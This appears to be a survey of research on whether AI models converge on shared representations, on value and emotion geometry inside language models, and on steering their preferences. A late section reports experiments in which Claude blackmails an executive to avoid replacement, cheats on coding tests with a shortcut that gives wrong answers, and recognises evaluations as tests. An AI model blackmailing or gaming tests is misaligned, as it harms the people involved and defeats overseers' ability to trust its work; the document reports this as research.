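2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest score.
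3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a larger one scores 0.80 with a threshold of 0.76. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

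Searching more layers raises the threshold only slowly. The bound on the extra chance similarity grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs, so going from 144 pairs to 2,304 raises the bound by about a quarter.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between agreement on near neighbours and language ability stayed at about 0.85, but agreement on the distances to those neighbours disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other. They see this as a refinement of the original, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours.

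In a reply from October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have removed the trend. They point out that the layers with the highest score after shuffling are not necessarily the ones that really match best. Those layers tend to have activity spread over many dimensions, where chance similarity is greatest. If chance similarity in them grows faster with model size than the real match does, the corrected score can fall even though the match is improving. The procedure remains a valid test of whether two models have anything in common, but it is less reliable for comparing models of different sizes.

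Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows how consistently CKA with vision models rose as the language models got larger, from 1 (always rose) to −1 (always fell).

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. In comparisons of a middle layer or the last layer, without a search for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families.

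This reopens the question of whether models converge globally, but it doesn't show that they do. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, though Shi and colleagues had predicted it would not. The analysis included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. The trends also depend on clipping extreme activity values, a preparatory step from the original study. Without clipping, the trend at BLOOMZ's middle layer fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for near neighbours. Even the better-supported half of the Aristotelian hypothesis therefore depends on this step.

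### What the models agree on

Unlike the near-neighbour measure, CKA takes in all the items and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. Two models can share a link in this tree even if it is much longer in one of them. Agreement on the links rose with model capability, as agreement on neighbours did, and remained after the correction. The paper concludes that models converge on relations among items at both small and large scales, and much less on distances.

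Both parts of this conclusion need some qualification. A spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share, so the tree is mostly another measure of near neighbours. At its strictest setting, the test of distances counts a link that is 0.01% longer in one model as only 37% of a full match, and separately trained networks could hardly be expected to pass that. The trend had already weakened at a looser but still strict setting, where a 1% difference gets the same penalty.

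Measured agreement also depends on the number of items. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest are roughly the closest 1%, and one car may be another's neighbour only because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest match for a car is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Agreement was stable across collection sizes when the paper compared the closest 1% instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

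Shi and colleagues object that at least part of this fall comes from looking at ever-closer neighbours. But agreement doesn't always fall. In their own tests on up to 16,384 images, it dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085 between vision and language models but hardly changed between copies of a Pythia model trained from different random seeds. Koepke and colleagues also found that language models from different families, given the same captions, agreed almost completely on how images within a category relate to each other (0.94 to 0.98 on RSA). Longer captions brought language models closer to vision models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

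So language models share fine detail with other language models, and broad categories with vision models. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, so their agreement with each other is less surprising than "independently trained" suggests. Recent language models don't continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where their agreement with vision models seems to have levelled off, but the trend partly continues on tests closer to text prediction.

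*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that this mixture arises because a network represents each object as a weighted sum of its attributes. Fraud and bribery would share "dishonest", "crime" and "money", so any good model should place them close together. But one model may give "crime" a large weight while another emphasises "money", which changes the distances to everything else. The paper proves that under these assumptions, the number of shared attributes nearly determines an object's close neighbours, while the overall arrangement can differ. In support, it reports that separating activity into attribute-like features often made models look more alike, and that models agree more on common words than on rare ones.

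On this account, two models could both represent fraud as similar to bribery, while one represents fraud as closer to murder and the other as closer to a parking offence.

### Before training and after the decision

Some of the agreement between models does not come from what they learn. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models from eight families, and added two larger models to check the main result. Average similarity (CKA) was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random weights.

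High dimensionality could inflate both figures but can't fully explain them, because agreement on near neighbours showed the same pattern (0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones), with a chance level below 0.01. Shared architecture is a better explanation. All these models are transformers, which combine information from earlier positions in the text, add the result to their existing activity and rescale it. Even with random weights, such a network responds to crude properties of its input, as untrained GPT2-XL does to sentence length and position. Two untrained transformers presumably represent the same problems as similar because those problems have similar lengths, formats or wording.

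Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data. The scores don't establish the second claim. Training may have replaced similarity based on problem length with similarity based on meaning, in which case little of the remaining 0.612 would come from the architecture. Comparing problems of the same length and format would help to distinguish these explanations. The finding does mean that the similarity between two transformers may overstate how similar either would be to a brain, which has a different architecture.

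The researchers then divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), except in maths. This is some evidence against the idea that models resemble each other because they all represent reality accurately.

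But the drop after the decision point could have a more mundane cause. Late layers prepare the next token, so two models that reason identically may differ there because one starts its reply with "To" and the other with "The". A separate comparison in the paper also found a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

A further experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to detect correct answers in one model was 66% accurate in others, and deleting the information it relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers on average. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the probe may have missed the information the models use.

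### From models to brains

Huh and colleagues briefly extend their hypothesis to brains, which must also extract the structure of the world from images, sounds and language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that if models approach a representation of the real world as they improve, and brains represent the same world, then models and brains should become more alike. Brain scores should therefore rise when a model is larger and more capable, trains on more tasks, or learns from more kinds of input.

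They checked these predictions against 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025, judging whether each study's results agreed. Most of the evidence supported the predictions. Adding images, sound or video to text was the most reliable way to raise brain scores. Larger models usually did better, but in one study that advantage shrank or reversed after the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions. In another, a model trained on 100 million words had nearly the same brain score as models trained on billions. Training on many kinds of instructions raised scores by 6% on average in one study but had no significant effect in another that compared models of equal size.

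The study most relevant to human values tested models on brain recordings of people making moral judgements. Neither fine-tuning the models on moral reasoning nor fine-tuning them on the recordings consistently improved their results.

This is a fairly weak test of convergence. Of the 25 studies, 22 predicted brain activity by regression, which can't show whether the same items are neighbours in models and brains. Shared neighbours are the part of the hypothesis with the best support in comparisons between models. The predictions also follow from a simpler idea, that better models extract more information from text for the regression to use.

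Huh and colleagues mention that models might also come to resemble people because developers often try to build systems that think and perform as people do. Developers may therefore keep the designs that turn out human-like, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Why shared facts don't imply shared goals

The case for convergence depends on models having something to converge on. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies the hypothesis to systems that predict how an environment will change, and identifies predictive consistency as the pressure that makes them converge. Two systems that predict the same environment well have to keep track of the same things in it. No similar pressure makes their goals converge. A burglar and a security guard both need to know which window is unlocked, and the better they know the building, the more their mental maps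 will agree, but they still want opposite things to happen.

Philosophers have a related reason to doubt that similarity scores reveal what an internal state means. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. These correlations alone don't determine whether the state represents "a dog" or "a dog or a badly lit horse". On the theories they favour, the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system does with the state. A burglar and a guard may both know that a window is unlocked, but the burglar will climb in and the guard will lock it. A measure that compares only what they know about the window will miss this difference.

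Usama and Chang draw a comparison with mammals. The early visual areas of all mammals detect edges in similar ways, but the systems that plan and decide vary widely between species.

Goals can affect which facts a creature represents. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, and that a tick's consists largely of differences in temperature. If two animals represent the same things, that may be some evidence that they need the same things. This inference is much weaker for a language model, because it has to represent what people care about to predict what they write, whatever its own goals are, if it has any.

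A language model also lacks some of the information that shapes human goals, such as the signals of hunger and pain that the brain receives from the body. The model has only what people have written about them. Huh and colleagues accept that systems with fundamentally different information can't converge fully, so their hypothesis gives no reason to expect a model to acquire the drives behind those signals.

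It does give some reason to expect models to represent human values as facts about people. If models agree on values as they do on images and captions, they should share the broad groupings but may differ in how they weigh one value against another.

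## Do models organise values and emotions as people do?

If language models learn the broad groupings of human values, their internal activity should reflect those groupings. Researchers can test this by finding how a model represents each value, then comparing those representations with the Schwartz value circle.

### Finding a direction for a value

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used a common method:

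1. Collect a model's answers to questions that bear on values. They used 26,334 questions that people had really put to chatbots.
2. For each value, have another language model sort the answers into those that express it and those that don't.
3. Record one layer's activity for each answer, averaged over the answer's tokens.
4. Average the activity within each group and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{expressed}} - \bar{a}_{\text{unexpressed}}$$

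Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, which average (5, 3) for answers that express benevolence and (2, 3) for the rest. The direction for benevolence is the difference between these averages, (3, 0). The second number is 0 because its average is the same in both groups. Adding the direction to the model's activity makes its answers express benevolence more strongly, so the direction is more than an accident of how the answers were sorted.

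The subtraction removes only what the two groups of texts have in common, so the choice of texts matters. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, first had GPT-4o write texts with and without the value of security. The texts with the value often mentioned digital and financial matters, and the two groups shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words. A direction based on these texts would partly represent computers and money. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value while keeping the setting and sentence structure, which raised the number of shared words to 17. They trained a probe to tell the groups apart and used the direction in which its score rises fastest, instead of subtracting averages.

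Researchers usually compare two values by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. If a model reproduces the circle, neighbouring values should have the highest cosines and opposing values the lowest.

### Security next to self-direction

Jin and colleagues made this comparison in a middle layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model. Values from the same part of the circle had similar directions, but so did security and self-direction, which belong on opposite sides. They conclude that the model learned something from its training text about how values relate, but did not reproduce the human system. They judged the pattern from a chart of the similarities, without checking how much similarity to expect by chance.

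The misplaced pair could result from the similarity measure. All ten directions might share a component, such as the difference between describing someone favourably and unfavourably. Suppose security is (3, 1) and self-direction is (3, −1), with the shared component first. Their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the average of all ten directions is (3, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The same two directions can look alike or opposed depending on whether the researcher subtracts the average first.

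### The circle in spontaneous and instructed answers

Han and colleagues extracted two directions for each value, one from the model's spontaneous answers and one from its answers when instructed to act as someone who holds the value. They then split each pair into an axis the two directions share and an axis along which they differ.

In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. On these dimensions, the values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's broad groups. The axes of difference showed no such pattern.

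Ten unrelated directions at right angles to each other would give a figure of only 2/9, or 22%, so the shared axes do have a simple structure. But that structure need not be a circle, since ten values can lie on a flat map in any order. To test the order, the researchers rotated and scaled the map to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. The table shows how well the map fits ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect), along with two baselines, one with random directions and one with shuffled value labels.

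| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four broad groups* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| *Ten values* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The paper calls the fit for the four groups strong, but random directions also score above 0.5, because it's easy to rotate four points into roughly the right places. With all ten values, only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beats random directions. All three models beat the shuffled labels, so the order of the values isn't arbitrary, but the evidence for a circle is modest.

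The axes may also contain things other than values. Han and colleagues looked for the individual neurons that contribute most to each axis. The top two for tradition respond to religion and spiritual practice, as expected, but the top three for achievement respond to technical terms, place names and statistics.

### Twenty values and more models

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, ran a larger test with a version of the theory that has 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. If two values are $k$ steps apart around the circle, the predicted similarity of their directions is

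$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

For each value they used 200 pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the value and one neutral. Most of the value-expressing answers came from real arguments that people had labelled with the values they appealed to. The researchers subtracted the average direction, then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities over all 190 pairs of values. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

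| How they obtained the directions | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity on value-expressing answers, with no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference between sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Search for whatever changes the model's answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The match was better in the base model, so the circle-like structure seems to come from learning to predict text, and post-training weakens it. The models in the two earlier studies were all post-trained, which may be one reason those results were less clear. The match also improved with size, from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma-3 grew from 1 to 12 billion. Rankings between families are less certain, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.37 in the paper's comparison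 of model families, below Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.50 in its comparison of methods, above Qwen3.5-9B.

The last row of the table shows that a direction can influence a model's answers without having a sensible place on the circle. In the Qwen base model, the directions in that row raised the rate of value-aligned answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the contrast-based methods.

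Part of the correlation may come from the labels instead of the model, because many of the arguments had several labels. If the same argument counts as an example of both caring for one's friends and concern for everyone, the two directions will be similar however the model represents them. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test on a set in which about half the examples had a single label. The correlation for the difference between averages fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and the no-contrast baseline fell from 0.22 to 0.12. They point out that the mix of examples had changed too. The correlation was still clearly above the baseline, and it stayed close to the original 0.46 when they used entirely new examples (0.44) or paraphrased every text (0.46).

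The paper reports a probability below $10^{-13}$ that its best result is due to chance. This figure overstates the evidence, because the 190 similarities all come from the same 20 directions and so aren't independent. But a correlation of 1 isn't a reasonable target, because Steinmetz and colleagues found that human ratings don't form a perfect circle either. Running human ratings through the same calculation would show how far 0.51 is from a human score.

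### Two thousand emotional videos

Researchers can compare how a model organises emotions with brain recordings as well as with what people report. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) used 2,180 video clips of about five seconds each, covering emotions from fear to romance. They showed Qwen2-VL 7B, a model that processes video and text, three clips at a time and asked which one evoked a noticeably different emotion from the other two. It made 7.1 million of these judgements. Llama 3.1 70B, which processes only text, made 5.5 million from written descriptions of the clips.

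The researchers then gave each clip $i$ a list of 30 numbers, $x_i$, chosen to predict which two clips of any three the model would group together:

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ together}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

For example, if the three products are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. These lists of numbers make up the model's map of emotions.

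The human maps came from existing ratings. Between 9 and 17 online workers had rated each clip on 34 emotions, and others had rated it on 14 scales such as pleasantness. The researchers simulated people's odd-one-out choices by grouping the two clips with the most similar ratings, rather than asking people to make them. They then used RSA to compare each map with fMRI recordings of five people who had watched the clips. Qwen2-VL's map matched the brain activity better than Llama's, and better than the human maps, even when the researchers combined both kinds of rating.

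Du and colleagues conclude that similarity judgements capture the brain's organisation of emotion more faithfully than rating scales do. Their design can't establish this, because the simulated human choices contain no information beyond the ratings. Testing the conclusion would require people to make the odd-one-out judgements themselves, which the researchers name as a next step. The ratings also came from people other than the five viewers, so the result doesn't mean that a model knew what the viewers felt better than the viewers themselves did.

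Qwen2-VL may have done better simply because its map retained more of what was on the screen. A clip of a spider and a clip of a cliff edge can get identical ratings for fear while looking nothing alike. The ratings don't capture this difference, but a model that has just watched both clips may group them partly by appearance, and the brain's visual areas respond to appearance. Qwen2-VL's advantage did show up in visual areas, including one that processes motion, although it also appeared in a region involved in thinking about other people. One could test this explanation by removing from the brain recordings everything that an ordinary vision model can predict, then comparing the maps again. Also, the map is based on Qwen2-VL's answers, so it doesn't show how the model's internal activity is organised.

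*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's emotion ratings with people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated how strongly 550 videos would evoke each of 80 emotions. The distances between videos in its ratings correlated at 0.56 with those in human ratings, compared with 0.86 between two groups of people. An algorithm then tried to match the videos across the model's and people's ratings using only these distances, without being told which video was which. It matched 51% of videos to one in the right broad category, but only 2.4% to the same video. Between the two groups of people, the figures were 66% and 16%.

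Gemini's worst errors involved context. In one clip, a man kisses a pregnant woman and then shoves her against a wall several times. People reported negative emotions, while Gemini gave high ratings for "romantic" and "sexy". Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like this. Still, as with values, the broad groups match better than the details.

### Knowing the map without holding the values

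All of these maps could reflect what the models know about people. Human text often describes generous people who turn down power and cautious people who avoid adventure. The study by Coelho and colleagues suggests that knowing what value words mean may be enough to produce something like the circle.

The method for extracting directions favours this explanation. It contrasts texts that express a value with texts that don't, so the resulting direction describes the text, whoever is speaking in it. Han and colleagues found the circle in what a model's spontaneous answers have in common with answers it gives in an assigned role. The model can play a lover of power in one conversation and a traditionalist in the next, and the same axes serve for both. That is what one would expect from general knowledge of values. (It doesn't rule out values of the model's own, since an honest actor presumably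 uses the same concept of honesty on and off the stage.)

The circle also doesn't show which values a model favours. As with the helper and the thief, reversing every direction leaves the similarities between the directions unchanged.

The circle describes how priorities vary together across people. An equivalent test for models would measure the priorities of many models with different priorities, based on their choices, and check whether they vary together in the same way. Finding similar directions inside a single model is closer to showing that values have similar meanings than to showing that priorities vary together.

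A controlled experiment could separate knowing about a value from holding it. Researchers would train two copies of one model to make opposite choices, one putting its own gain first and the other putting other people first. They would check that both copies still predict other people's choices equally well. Each copy would then face two versions of the same situation, such as a customer overpaying a shop by $94. In one version, it would predict what a described shopkeeper will do. In the other, it would run the shop and decide for itself.

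If the circle is only knowledge, both copies should have the same map, and the map should not help predict which copy will keep the money. If a copy also has values of its own, some internal state should differ between the copies when they decide for themselves, and that state should match their own choices rather than the shopkeeper's. None of the three studies of value directions includes this comparison. Even a state that passed the test might result from a decision already made, such as preparation to write the word "refund", so the researchers would also have to alter the state and see whether the choice changed.

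## Do these representations drive what a model chooses?

To test whether altering an internal state changes a model's choices, researchers first need a record of what the model chooses without intervention. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) built such records for 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes.

### From pairwise choices to utilities

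The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. They then assumed that the worth of an outcome $x$ varies a little from one question to the next, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

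$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. The model's utilities are the means that best reproduce all its choices.

A model's preferences may not fit any set of utilities. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences among a quarter of all triples of options, for instance preferring a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. In the largest models, this happened less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and utilities predicted their choices more accurately. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the best models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

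Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity as it read a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted the pairwise choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. These models therefore contain the utility information, but a probe can't show whether they use it to choose.

The utilities inferred from GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure depends heavily on the method, because the researchers assumed that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. If a tenfold increase in lives adds 1 to utility, then a gap of 1 between two countries becomes an exchange rate of ten to one. The question format also didn't let the model answer that all lives count equally. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and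 colleagues, 2026) builds on the same method but repeats a warning from Khan and colleagues that question format substantially affects what such tests measure.

It's also unclear whose preferences these are. Mazeika and colleagues had a Llama model simulate American politicians and used the same procedure to estimate each simulated politician's utilities. If one model can simulate many politicians, its coherent choices may reflect the preferences of whichever character it is playing.

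### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) directly altered the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They began with 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, conveying the emotion without naming it. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activity varies in unemotional dialogues.

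The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking a painkiller and asked for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, with every other word unchanged, increased activity along the "terrified" vector.

To measure preferences, the researchers had Claude choose between two activities at a time, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its rating tended to be (r = 0.71). Ratings tended to be lower for activities that activated the "hostile" vector more (r = −0.74).

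They then tried steering, adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. They added an emotion vector while Claude read half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had best predicted the ratings also changed them most (r = 0.85).

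This took a large push, half the typical size of the activity. Much smaller pushes changed how Claude behaved under pressure. In one scenario, Claude handles a company's email and learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up a list faster than any honest solution can, but a shortcut that gives wrong answers on other lists would pass the tests. The table shows how often Claude misbehaved when the push was a twentieth of the typical size of the activity.

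| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

On seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 70% of the time under strong steering toward "desperate", compared with about 5% under strong steering away from it. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the released version identifies the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

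When the researchers steered Claude toward "desperate" on the coding task, it cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so the cheating didn't depend on an emotional tone. Unpleasant feeling in general doesn't explain the results either, since steering toward "sad" reduced blackmail, as did steering toward "happy". Strong steering toward "angry" made Claude expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage for blackmail. Steering toward "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude more inclined to go along with users' false beliefs, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher.

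These vectors come from stories about other people, and they also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. So the internal states that help a model predict what a desperate person will do can also push its own choices in the same direction. A model would be doing the same thing if its knowledge of the clerk's conscience governed how it handled a customer's overpayment, although the states here are emotions rather than values.

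Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern "functional emotions". They say it doesn't imply that the model feels anything, and that their experiments don't address whether it could. They also expect many other representations to contribute to behavior as complicated as blackmail.

Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. The researchers used the same vectors to measure activity in the base model just before each reply. Activity across emotions correlated with the finished model's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training increased activity for emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced it for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The two models also had similar preferences among the 64 activities, but the finished model's preference for the unsafe and misaligned ones was consistently weaker. The comparison assumes that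 each vector represents the same emotion in both models, which other tests of Sonnet 4.5 support.

### One preference vector, several personas

A language model can simulate many characters, or personas, including the helpful assistant that most users meet. Some personas want to do things the assistant would refuse. A model could produce such a persona in two ways, which the helper and the thief from the four-acts example help explain.

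The thief had the same goodness numbers as the helper but picked the act with the lowest number. An evil persona might work the same way, choosing whatever the model rates worst while the model still rates harm as bad. Or the rating itself might change, so that harm counts as good while the persona is active. Raising a harmless task's rating would distinguish the two, because the first kind of persona should then avoid the task and the second should choose it.

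Gilg and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and converted the choices into utilities. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's internal activity at the end of each task description. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and at 0.83 and 0.87 when whole topics were left out of the training data. A probe trained on a text encoder, a separate network that summarises what a text is about, did worse.

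For the evil persona, the prompt described Damien Kross, a man who takes pleasure in suffering. The researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, added a reply that carried out each task, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The table gives the average rating of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones.

| Source of the rating | Assistant | Evil persona |
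|---|---|---|
| Gemma's preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's rating reversed, as the second design predicts. The encoder's rating did not reverse, although it received the same text, including the description of Kross. This is the clearest case; in Qwen, and in Gemma before the reply, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not change sign.

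The vector also responds to much smaller changes. In one test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and the versions differed in only one sentence, which said, for example, that the person was fascinated or bored by talks on AI. When the researchers compared the versions, the probe ranked the task matching that sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

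The steering results also favour the second design. When the researchers added the preference vector while Gemma read one task and subtracted it while Gemma read the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. Swapping the addition and subtraction reduced this to about 1%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The vector came from the assistant's choices alone, yet it had nearly as much control over six other personas, changing their chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average. The evil persona chose a harmless task when the vector was added for that task. This also counts against the idea that the vector only makes Gemma follow its persona instructions more closely, since those instructions told it to avoid harmless tasks.

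Gilg and colleagues changed the activity while the model was still reading the options, so the vector can't just record a decision already made. It could still mean something closer to "pick this one" than "this is good". Other results suggest it has a broader meaning than "pick this one", since it separates true statements from false ones, and adding it throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation based on how much a task stands out in the prompt.

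The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should predict the evil persona's choices slightly worse than chance. Instead, when the probe was applied to Gemma's activity under the evil persona, its predictions correlated with that persona's choices at +0.24. This correlation is weak, but when probes were trained on one of seven personas and tested on another, all 42 combinations beat the corresponding baseline. The simplest explanation is that the personas share some of the mechanisms for evaluating options, and the active persona determines which options are rated highly.

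It's less clear how much different personas share these representations. Steering with the vector didn't work on Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, instead of describing a sadist in the prompt, probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the assistant in either direction (r = −0.10 and 0.05). Yet a probe trained on the ordinary version of a small Llama model beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters, including a malicious one. They suggest that smaller models may represent different personas' preferences in the same space, while larger models keep them separate. If so, shared representations might matter less in the larger models people rely on.

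### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a closer parallel to the brain's reward system. They define the value $V(s_t)$ of a partly written answer as the chance that the model will go on to reach the correct solution. The temporal-difference error is the change in this value from one step to the next:

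$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1, a paragraph that raises the estimated chance of success from 40% to 70% produces an error of +0.3. After the last step, the actual result (1 or 0) replaces the new estimate. The reward-prediction error in the two-step task is the same idea applied to a single outcome.

The researchers trained a small network to estimate the value from one layer's activity, then removed the inputs it weighted least. The network worked about as well with fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons, which they call value neurons. To find "dopamine neurons", they had the model finish its answer many times from the end of each paragraph, estimated the chance of success at each point, and looked for neurons whose activity predicted changes in that chance. In their examples, such a neuron's activity peaks when the model finds a key step and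 dips when its logic goes wrong.

To test causation, they set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. On a set of maths problems, this reduced a Qwen model's accuracy from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers tested. Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%, and the most damaging of the other methods for selecting neurons left it at 65.8%. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons lowered scores by about 40 points on two maths benchmarks and 16 on a third reasoning benchmark, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

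Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Probes trained on different samples might pick out different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may have unusually large activity, in which case silencing them could disrupt much more than value. Silencing the selected neurons in one layer cut accuracy to 1.2%, which also suggests broader disruption, since a model that had lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should still solve some easy problems. The contrast with factual recall is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a maths solution can take hundreds of tokens and a small fault at each one can add up.

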